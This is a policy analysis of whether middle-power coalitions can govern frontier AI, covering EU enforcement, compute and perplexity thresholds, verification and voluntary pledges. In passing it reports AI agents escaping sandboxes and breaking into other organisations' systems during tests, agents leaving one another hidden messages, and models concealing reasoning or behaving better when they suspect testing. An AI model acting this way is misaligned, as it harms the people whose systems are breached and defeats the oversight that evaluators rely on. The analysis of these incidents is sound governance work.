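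Competing forums would cause practical problems if companies had to follow incompatible rules. If a developer that lost control of an AI agent had to classify the incident differently for the Paris signatories, China and the UN, officials would struggle to count such incidents or see whether they were becoming more common. New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident to avoid this problem. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together, argues that shared frameworks help by giving everyone a common language.

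A shared system for classifying AI incidents would be a modest first step. The Paris signatories said they saw value in aligning how they classify incidents, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, already has a system that supporters of the G7's Hiroshima process want more people to use. If the UN adopted a compatible version after hearing from other countries, a universal forum would be building on a small group's work. This would also fit the role that one speaker at the Brookings event thought most plausible for the UN, which was to coordinate existing bodies as a conductor does an orchestra.

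For now, Norway and Finland need the UN to take up the institution they have called for, while the Paris signatories can do most of their work through technical bodies and bilateral agreements. Participants in July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. The two governments have since agreed a narrow deal on AI incidents. If they shared their definition of an incident with the UN, other countries could begin to report incidents using the same definition without joining either camp.

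## Can a coalition shape frontier AI without the United States and China?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and their closest rivals are mostly Chinese. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed the September Call or the Paris Call. A Norwegian minister who decided that a training run in California was too dangerous would have no power under Norwegian law to stop it.

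The signatories can still influence developers because they have a few things developers need, the most useful being access to the European market. But they have rarely used any of these to make AI safer, and neither call requires them to do so.

### Where the models and computing power are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts the notable models released in 2025, meaning those that advanced the field, were widely cited or had historical importance. The model data come from Epoch AI, a research group that also estimates where the world's AI chips end up. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate the American share of computing power added since 2022 at 72%.

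| Place | Notable models, 2025 | AI computing power added since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 72% |
| China | 30 | About 10% |
| Elsewhere | South Korea 5; Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong 1 each | About 18% |

Other counts for 2025 are somewhat higher, probably because Epoch keeps adding models to its database, but the balance between countries is much the same. The fifty highest-ranked foundation models are all American or Chinese, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability.

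The American lead in computing power is growing. Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Epoch's work, says the United States took 78% of the new capacity in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are less powerful. The European Union has less than 5% of frontier computing power, according to a chart in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026).

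Even data centres in other countries often belong to American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Britain is a partial exception among the signatories. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could regulate the work of many of its researchers. Google could move that work to California, but it would lose people who did not want to go.

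### Why a club needs a penalty

The economist William Nordhaus explained in a 2015 paper, *Climate Clubs*, why voluntary climate agreements usually achieve little. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while every country shares the benefit. Each government therefore does best when the others make cuts and it does not.

Nordhaus proposed a club whose members cut emissions and charge a tariff on imports from everyone else. A state joins when exclusion costs it more than compliance. He tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions. The only stable coalitions without a penalty for outsiders barely cut emissions, but a small tariff could keep a large coalition stable while its members made deep cuts.

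AI safety has a similar problem, because the developer and its home country have to spend time and money on careful testing, while people everywhere benefit from the lower risk. The following example uses invented numbers.

In a hypothetical group of ten countries of equal size, each has an AI industry. Following strict safety rules costs a country $5 billion a year and makes all ten countries safer, itself included, by an amount worth $1 billion a year to each. If all ten follow the rules, each gets $10 billion of safety for $5 billion and comes out $5 billion ahead. But a country that drops out still gets $9 billion of safety from the other nine and pays nothing. That is $4 billion better than staying, so it drops out, and the others have the same reason to do so.

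Now suppose club members restrict outsiders' AI sales, and each member's restrictions cost an outsider $1 billion a year. The table shows the yearly result, in billions of dollars, for a country deciding whether to join.

| Countries already in the club | Stay out, no penalty | Stay out, with penalty | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

A country is always better off staying out of the club if members keep their markets open to outsiders. If members close their markets to outsiders, joining becomes the better choice once the club has five members. A club of three attracts nobody, because losing access to three markets costs an outsider less than following the rules.

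A club without a penalty tends to stay small or weak. It can still attract members by requiring very little. If the rules in this example cost less than $1 billion, every country would gain by following them, even if no others did. But rules that cheap would probably require little beyond what countries were already willing to do.

Neither the September Call nor the Paris Call penalises outsiders. The September Call still gained signatures after its launch, but signing it required almost nothing of a government.

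Real countries also differ from the ten in the example. The United States is far larger than any signatory and could retaliate with tariffs or restrictions of its own. Penalties would hurt the club too. If Canada shut out American models, its hospitals and businesses would lose some of the best AI available.

The United States can use exclusion more easily than the countries that want international controls can. In June it cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that the order took effect within days, faster than any government could buy a replacement, and that the United States could then restore access to chosen partners. In return, it can ask for concessions such as limits on cooperation with China. It is therefore better placed than those countries to run a club of Nordhaus's kind.

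The signatories can put pressure on companies directly, without recruiting the American government. OpenAI, for example, can obey a law in Europe whether or not the US government supports it.

### The European Union's market

The EU can already penalize AI developers under its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. It can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine developers that break the rules.

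The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so 3% would be $390 million. A decision in 2027 would use the 2026 figure, which will be higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum would be $12 billion.

These are large sums, but 3% of a year's revenue is only about eleven days' worth. A company might choose the fine if it expected to lose the lead because of a three-month delay. Losing the right to sell a model to the EU's 450 million people would be harder to accept.

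Using that power would also hurt Europeans, and companies know it. In 2024 Meta withheld a new AI model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The Commission can credibly threaten to withdraw a model that has close substitutes, but it would find this much harder with one that thousands of European companies depend on.

The first serious test may come soon. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. In October, the Commission had asked the companies how their agents broke into other organisations' systems and whether any victims were based in the EU. A spokesperson said on the record only that officials were assessing the replies.

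However, the agents were taking part in tests, and the AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the law's reach when the AI Office made its inquiries. If the Commission's interpretation is rejected, its powers will be weakest during testing, when this summer's agents escaped.

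Experts also disagree about whether European rules change what companies do elsewhere, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both positions. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller safety documents only for Europe. The EU's data protection law spread because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply with it, and running a weaker system for other countries made no sense, but extra paperwork is much cheaper to confine to one market. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that accepts the code will find it too expensive to make a different version for each market.

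Both can be right about different rules. A company can easily write one risk report for the EU and a shorter one for everyone else. But it trains a model only once, so if it isolates its test computers better to satisfy the EU, people in Australia and Canada are safer too. European law could therefore help other countries most by governing training and internal tests, where its legal reach is most uncertain.

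This power belongs to the EU, not the coalition. The Commission's president signed the September Call, but the EU can enforce the AI Act without Norway, Canada or Britain. Those countries would have to pass their own laws to add their markets to the EU's.

Few jurisdictions outside the United States and China have shaped frontier AI. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use and regulate the models. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous conduct and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found.

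The study is a working paper, and its figures describe the law on 30 July 2026, before the leaders began their campaign. Even so, it shows that Washington isn't the only cause of many of these governments' weakness. A country doesn't need a treaty to require incident reports from any company that sells AI to its residents. Schwab and colleagues similarly argue that governments can close gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit.

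### Chips, money, energy and people

The Netherlands, which signed both calls, may have the most powerful tool of any signatory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, describes those machines as a potential weapon that could cut any country off from advanced AI chips.

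So far the Dutch have used ASML to support American policy. Between 2022 and 2024 the two governments negotiated controls on sales of some of ASML's older machines to China, a case that *Challenges to Chokepoints* examines. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a legal claim over where they go.

Using ASML against American developers would be harder still. ASML's main customer for its newest machines is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip, so a ban would hurt Taiwan first. TSMC's existing machines would keep running for a while, but everyone who needs advanced chips would eventually suffer, including Europeans. A threat to do that much damage is hard to believe when the demand is only that OpenAI let in an outside evaluator.

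The current chip shortage would make such a threat more frightening. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that chip production is limiting how fast companies can add computing power, and that new factories take years to build. It concludes that the shortage gives the United States more leverage because American chips are in such demand. But the shortage also makes a dispute with the Netherlands more damaging.

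Signatories cannot outspend American companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private American AI investment reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, and projects that five large American companies will spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure and other capital in 2026.

Countries outside the United States and China own parts of the AI industry. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which manages about $2 trillion, has shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and most other large listed technology companies. Funds from Abu Dhabi and Singapore have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, and both governments signed the September Call. Shareholders can ask for safety reports and vote against directors. But these are minority stakes, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta control most of the votes at their companies. Norwegian governments have tried to keep their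 fund out of foreign policy, because a fund that looks political could become unwelcome abroad.

Canada, Norway and the United Arab Emirates have energy that data centres need, and they could make planning permission depend on safety measures. A government might require a data centre's operator to show that it can shut down a model running there. This would cost little and give inspectors a legal reason to enter the building. However, the condition would cover only a small part of the world's computing power, and a developer that disliked it could build in a country without one.

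The signatories may find it easier to attract skilled people than before. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, with most of the recent drop in the last year. Some of the people who don't move there could work for the signatories' testing bodies instead. That would do little to slow American companies, but it would help governments assess the companies' claims.

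### What the companies' signatures add

By Stanford HAI's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together released 26 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while Britain, Canada and France had one each. The Paris Call therefore covers more of the frontier through the companies that signed it than through the governments.

Signing does not let any government give OpenAI orders, but the promise of "strict compliance" with national standards could make it harder for the company to ask Washington for help opposing one of those standards.

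The companies that did not sign cause the same problem as outsiders in Nordhaus's model. If OpenAI stops a training run to investigate a strange result, Google, Meta and xAI can carry on and may catch up. The Paris Call does not protect its signatories against this, but a law that covers everyone who sells in a market does, so careful developers have good reason to prefer European enforcement to their own promises.

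### How the money laundering club reached outsiders

The Financial Action Task Force, whose standards against money laundering reach far beyond its members, shows how much a club can hurt outsiders economically. Officials from other countries assess each government's controls, and foreign banks grow wary of the places that the Task Force lists as weak. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, writing for the International Monetary Fund in 2021, estimated that being on the "grey list" reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

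Governments work hard to get off the list. The United Arab Emirates and Türkiye came off it in 2024 and South Africa in 2025, after each strengthened its laws or enforcement. All three later signed the September Call, so they have recent experience of changing their behaviour in response to a club they did not found.

This was possible partly because the United States was a founding member and much of the world's trade depends on dollar payments that pass through American banks. A country that ignored the Task Force risked losing access to those banks. In AI, the country with comparable power is outside the coalition.

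The Task Force could also rely on banks to do most of the enforcement. National supervisors can punish a bank that handles criminal money, so banks avoid risky customers without an order each time. Businesses that buy AI have no similar reason to avoid a careless developer. Insurers might refuse to cover companies that use such a developer's models, but governments have not required them to.

And the Task Force had detailed rules that assessors could check, whereas the Paris signatories have yet to write their common framework.

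Even with these advantages, the Task Force has been much tougher on small countries than on large ones. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States their lowest rating on an important rule requiring governments to be able to find out who really owns a company, but the United States never went on the list. An AI version would probably have the same trouble with the United States and China, the two large countries it would most need to influence.

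The signatories could copy part of the system on their own, listing developers instead of countries. They could publish the names of developers that had failed to report a serious incident or refused an independent evaluation, and stop buying from them until they complied. Government contracts are a small part of the market, but ministers already control them. The list would have more effect if the signatories bought AI jointly. Brookings recommends joint purchasing for a related purpose, to give these countries more choice between American and Chinese AI.

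### Can middle powers do much at all?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht makes the strongest argument that a coalition can't shape frontier AI without the United States and China. Leicht expects enforcement to fail as soon as it becomes a real burden, because a developer can "quickly enlist the US administration" and use its own economic weight against a rule it dislikes. European governments need American technology, trade and military protection, and would risk all three over one company's safety tests. On this view, small rules might survive because no one thinks they are worth fighting, but a rule that could stop a dangerous model would be defeated.

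Some of the evidence supports Leicht. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the AI Act, and the June order showed how quickly Washington can take access away.

But Leicht assumes that developers and the White House are on the same side, and in 2026 they often were not, as in the administration's quarrels with Anthropic. Washington might still defend Anthropic to avoid a precedent that could hurt OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic can't rely on that. The Commission's reported preparations are also evidence against Leicht, but they are weak evidence until it opens a case and makes a company do something it would rather not do. A fine that survived American pressure would be much stronger evidence.

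*Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, adds that trying to constrain the United States from outside has made it reject international governance more forcefully. That may be true of earlier efforts, but it can't explain the September Call's reception, because the Trump administration had rejected UN rules a year before Støre and Stubb published the Call.

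Leicht argues that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders, where their authority is clear. This would help if a hospital bought an unreliable model, but it would not have protected Australia's health database, because the agent that got in was not being supplied as a product in Australia.

Much of the other advice to middle powers is about getting access to frontier AI rather than making it safer. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) supports "sovereign AI" strategies. It advises countries to invest in one or two specialised parts of the supply chain and offer what they make to frontier companies in return for guaranteed access to models or computing power. It considers close alignment with either the United States or China the most coherent choice for many middle powers.

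A country that followed this advice would have something to bargain with, but it could use that influence only once. If the Netherlands used ASML to secure access to the best models, it would have less leverage to demand safety tests. The research group Forethought suggests combining the two aims. Middle powers would insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, then use the resulting economic strength to demand that any future superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China overpower them. Those countries would need a reliable way to check that the model would refuse.

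guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, proposes that allies pool their control of important supplies and bargain together. That would answer part of Leicht's objection, since Washington would find it harder to punish ten suppliers than one. But the Dutch would have to risk ASML's business for the sake of Canada or Norway, and neither call asks any government to take such a risk.

The most expensive alternative is for allies to build a frontier model themselves. Leicht has estimated the cost at about $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. That averages about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies in Brookings' figures expect to spend in 2026. Success would free the allies from dependence on Washington but add a competitor to the race that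 many of their leaders want to slow.

Some middle powers could instead mediate between the United States and China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that "technological swing states", countries with both technical ability and diplomatic flexibility, can play this role. Singapore is an obvious candidate, since it signed the September Call, joined the American-led Pax Silica and works with American testers. The lack of the penalty Nordhaus describes would matter less here, because a mediator needs the trust of both sides more than the power to punish either.

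Such mediation would be essential if the aim became to stop the most dangerous AI development altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say they think only a coalition led by the United States and China could do that. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere might reach the same point in a couple of years. If they are right, a lasting pause would need the United States, China and other countries to take part.

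## Can thresholds be set and compliance verified?

Governments that agree to pause dangerous AI development, or only to meet when a model becomes too capable, need to know when a model has reached that point and whether anyone is breaking the agreement. The leaders behind the September Call want an institution that could help with both, but they proposed no threshold and no way to verify compliance.

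Staff at the frontier companies had already warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By 29 July the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.

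They did not agree on the tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the US government stepped in. The statement is therefore good evidence that many people who build these models want a way to slow development, but it gives little guidance on how to create one.

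Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough of their own data to compare three measures: the computing power used in training, how well a model predicts text, and its test scores.

### Computing power

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This measure is attractive because developers know roughly, before a training run starts, how many operations it will take. Inspectors can also check the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run.

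On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that many used far fewer. Kaplan says better algorithms have done more than bigger training runs to make models capable. He thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. His disclosure gives lawmakers a reason to worry about the 10^26 threshold.

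If UN members had set up the leaders' institution in January 2026 and told it to convene states whenever a model's training compute reached 10^26 operations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, would have triggered a meeting, but most of the year's Claude models would not have. Astra's estimated total of about 9.4 × 10^26 is the highest in the Epoch AI figures that Our World in Data published in December.

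Anthropic did not say which models fell below the threshold. In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still be above it. If they are, the institution would have covered both of the models that Washington cut off from foreigners in June; otherwise, it would have covered neither. Outsiders can't check, because companies usually keep these figures secret. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no figure, and many of those are among the newest and best.

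A compute threshold can miss incidents as well as models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That would fit California's law, which requires reports only of incidents involving models above the threshold.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead, the level at which the EU's AI Act already presumes that a model poses systemic risk. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the advice more credible. But a lower threshold would help only temporarily. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result by two-thirds each year (an invented figure), a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2026 would need about 4 × 10^24 in 2029 and fall below the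 new threshold too. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time they would bring in more small companies and universities. The EU partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk if other evidence suggests the model is dangerous.

### Perplexity and the OpenAI proposal

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

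The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Companies usually publish the loss.

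Perplexity sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it keeps falling after models have reached full marks on ordinary tests. Developers can also measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve problems and act as an agent. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and to stop at each one until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

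Pachocki began by publishing OpenAI's own record. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that the company measures loss on its internal source code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built a wider proposal on this idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and they want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared so that careful companies do not fall behind. They said OpenAI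 had put itself at a competitive disadvantage in September when it paused work on its most capable models after an agent escaped a sandbox.

But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That describes the post fairly, since a limit without a number can't stop anyone. Publishing the data has had more effect. Anthropic released its own figures twelve days after Pachocki did.

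### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, because it does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's older models show how large that gain can be. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests, as reported by 机器之心.

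| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily distort a model's perplexity. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse than it is, and this would barely hurt its business because customers aren't paying for low perplexity. It could, for example, change the last steps of pretraining to raise perplexity without harming the finished product. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that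 occurs in the test text. An auditor would notice that trick, but finding subtler ones would take experts who can read the training code and data.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits, its larger recent models showed less misaligned behaviour than its smaller ones. The average misalignment score was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better only because it suspected it was being observed. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more without writing out reasoning that people can check.

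The table, his best evidence, shows that loss can't be the only limit, but not that a limit on loss would be useless. Larsen and colleagues still favour one if a competent third party enforces it. Each company now measures loss on different data, but they think the third party could easily put together a shared set of texts. They worry more that companies would keep inventing better algorithms while the limit held, then use them all at once when it was lifted. That could cause a sudden jump in ability just when governments had got used to a slower pace.

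Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly recommends tracking how much of the work of building models is done by AI and whether monitoring is improving. Using several measures together makes cheating harder than it would be with any single number, but it also makes an agreement harder to write.

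### Test results and red lines

Test results come closest to measuring what governments fear. A minister can understand "this model can break into a hospital's network" without knowing what loss is. Kaplan also thinks developers would find capability scores harder to fake, since a company that weakened its model to stay under a limit would lose customers. That deterrent applies only to models a company releases. By November Anthropic was using an unreleased model internally that scored 186.3, almost seven points above its best public one. The Hugging Face breach also involved an unreleased model.

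Recent models also make test results less reliable. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. They also often suspect that they are being tested. A test that finds a dangerous ability therefore gives states a sound reason to meet, but a test that finds none gives them only weak grounds for not meeting.

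Governments could ban certain acts outright instead of measuring models. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 asked them to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Pachocki. As of early December 2026, no forum had produced such an agreement.

The organisers endorsed no particular list, but their examples included bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, on AI that passes itself off as human, and on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Some of these bans would be much easier to verify than others. Anyone can check whether a chatbot admits to being a machine by asking it, but no nuclear power is likely to let foreigners inspect the computers that control its missiles. The United States and China have, however, already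 agreed on the principle that people should make the decision to launch.

### What evaluators need to see

Evaluators need different access for different checks. To check a compute limit, they need records of which chips ran, what they ran and for how long. To check perplexity, they need the training code, the data and the model as it was before reinforcement learning. To test for dangerous abilities, they need the model with its safeguards turned off. To find incidents, they need logs of what agents do inside the company. Someone reading such logs in May could have found the messages that OpenAI's agents left one another, which testing ChatGPT from outside would not have revealed.

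Anthropic plans to provide much of this access. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They are to check its safety practices, report incidents and track how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates its computing power. OpenAI has also committed to having such evaluators, according to 机器之心.

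This could make evaluation far better, but it would not be verification between states. A company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave or restrict what they publish. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American evaluator chosen by Anthropic, and American officials would feel the same about an evaluator working at a Chinese developer. Each side would want to send its own people, who would see secrets that the other side's companies have spent billions of dollars to develop.

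### What states can check from outside

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them, so governments could track new chips from the factory to the data centre without entering a laboratory. To find chips already in use, Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records and mandatory reporting with intelligence gathering, electricity readings, short-notice inspections, and whistleblowers.

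Electricity use is more likely to reveal a large computation done quickly on many chips than the same one done slowly on fewer. In a rough calculation, if each Nvidia H100 chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its peak speed for low-precision work, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in 12 days. They would draw about 140 megawatts with cooling, which is hard to hide from a satellite or a power company. But 10,000 chips could do the same work in four months on about 14 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres use.

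A site's electricity use also gives only an upper limit on how much computing it does. A developer can use the same chips to train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next, and the building looks much the same from above. Satellites cannot show which algorithm a developer is using, what its model scored on a test or whether an agent has escaped, and counting chips would not have revealed OpenAI's breach.

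Anthropic's disclosure makes outside checks look even weaker. backslashN called it very bad news for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because small, unmonitored groups of chips might soon be enough to do something dangerous. That may be too pessimistic about runs just below 10^26, which still need thousands of chips, but the worry will grow if algorithms keep improving.

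### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check a state's promises because it measures a physical material. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the totals with the state's records. They know roughly how much missing material is cause for alarm, because physics determines how much a bomb needs. The agency uses a figure of 8 kilograms for plutonium.

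Like uranium, AI chips can be counted, and in some ways they are easier to track, since many countries can mine uranium. But a chip is more like the machinery that enriches uranium than the uranium itself. The dangerous product is the trained model, a file that someone can copy in hours and send abroad, so an inspector who accounts for every declared chip still can't rule out a copy of the model elsewhere.

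Inspectors can also distinguish reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring enrichment. No comparable measurement separates a safe model from a dangerous one, as the problems with loss and test scores show. And the 8-kilogram figure can stay the same for decades, whereas the computation needed for a given level of AI falls as algorithms improve.

Nuclear inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991 that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared material. Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights to information and access, and many states have since accepted it. An AI inspectorate would need such rights from the beginning, because counting chips would miss much of what matters.

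### A full design

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, an executive council would govern a coalition of countries. The council would start with the United States and China and could add other powerful states. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban starts at a hundredth of the American states' threshold, which is low enough to stop all new frontier training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the treaty's limit.

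Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the banned level, so the cap on chips helps enforce the cap on training. But the same chips could pass 10^22, the level above which a run needs approval, in about a week. A small group could therefore carry out such a run without any inspector nearby, and the coalition would have to rely on tips and the threat of prosecution.

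Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored sites. They would need it to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which addresses Kaplan's point that computing power alone is a poor guide to ability. This restriction is the hardest part to verify, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, which monitoring electricity use would not detect. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak secrets, that the treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

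The September Call requires far less, because crossing one of its thresholds would lead only to a meeting. A false alarm would take up a few days of diplomats' time, whereas an overly strict ban can cripple an industry. The institution could therefore convene states whenever a developer met any of several low triggers: a training run above 10^25 operations, a sharp fall in loss, a worrying test result or a serious incident. Having several triggers would also make evasion harder, since a company that disguised one would still have to hide the others.

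Setting thresholds and verifying compliance would require developers to report on their internal models as well as their products. Outsiders learned how capable Anthropic's strongest model was in December because the company chose to publish a chart. The signatories could require such reports under their own laws before the institution exists.

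## Have voluntary pledges changed what AI companies do?

The Paris Call depends largely on companies keeping their word, and several signatories had made similar promises before. Most of them published the documents they had promised, but they were less reliable when a promise required them to stop work. OpenAI was also slow to tell a foreign government about a failure.

### What happened to the Seoul commitments

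At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep tolerable. The law firm Freshfields explains that the details were due before the French summit in February 2025.

Four more companies later joined the original 16, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve of the 20 have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

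The deadline seems to have prompted companies just behind the leaders to publish frameworks. More than half of the twelve frameworks came out in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and several appeared within days of the summit. But the three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all published theirs before the Seoul meeting opened, so the commitments can't be why they have frameworks.

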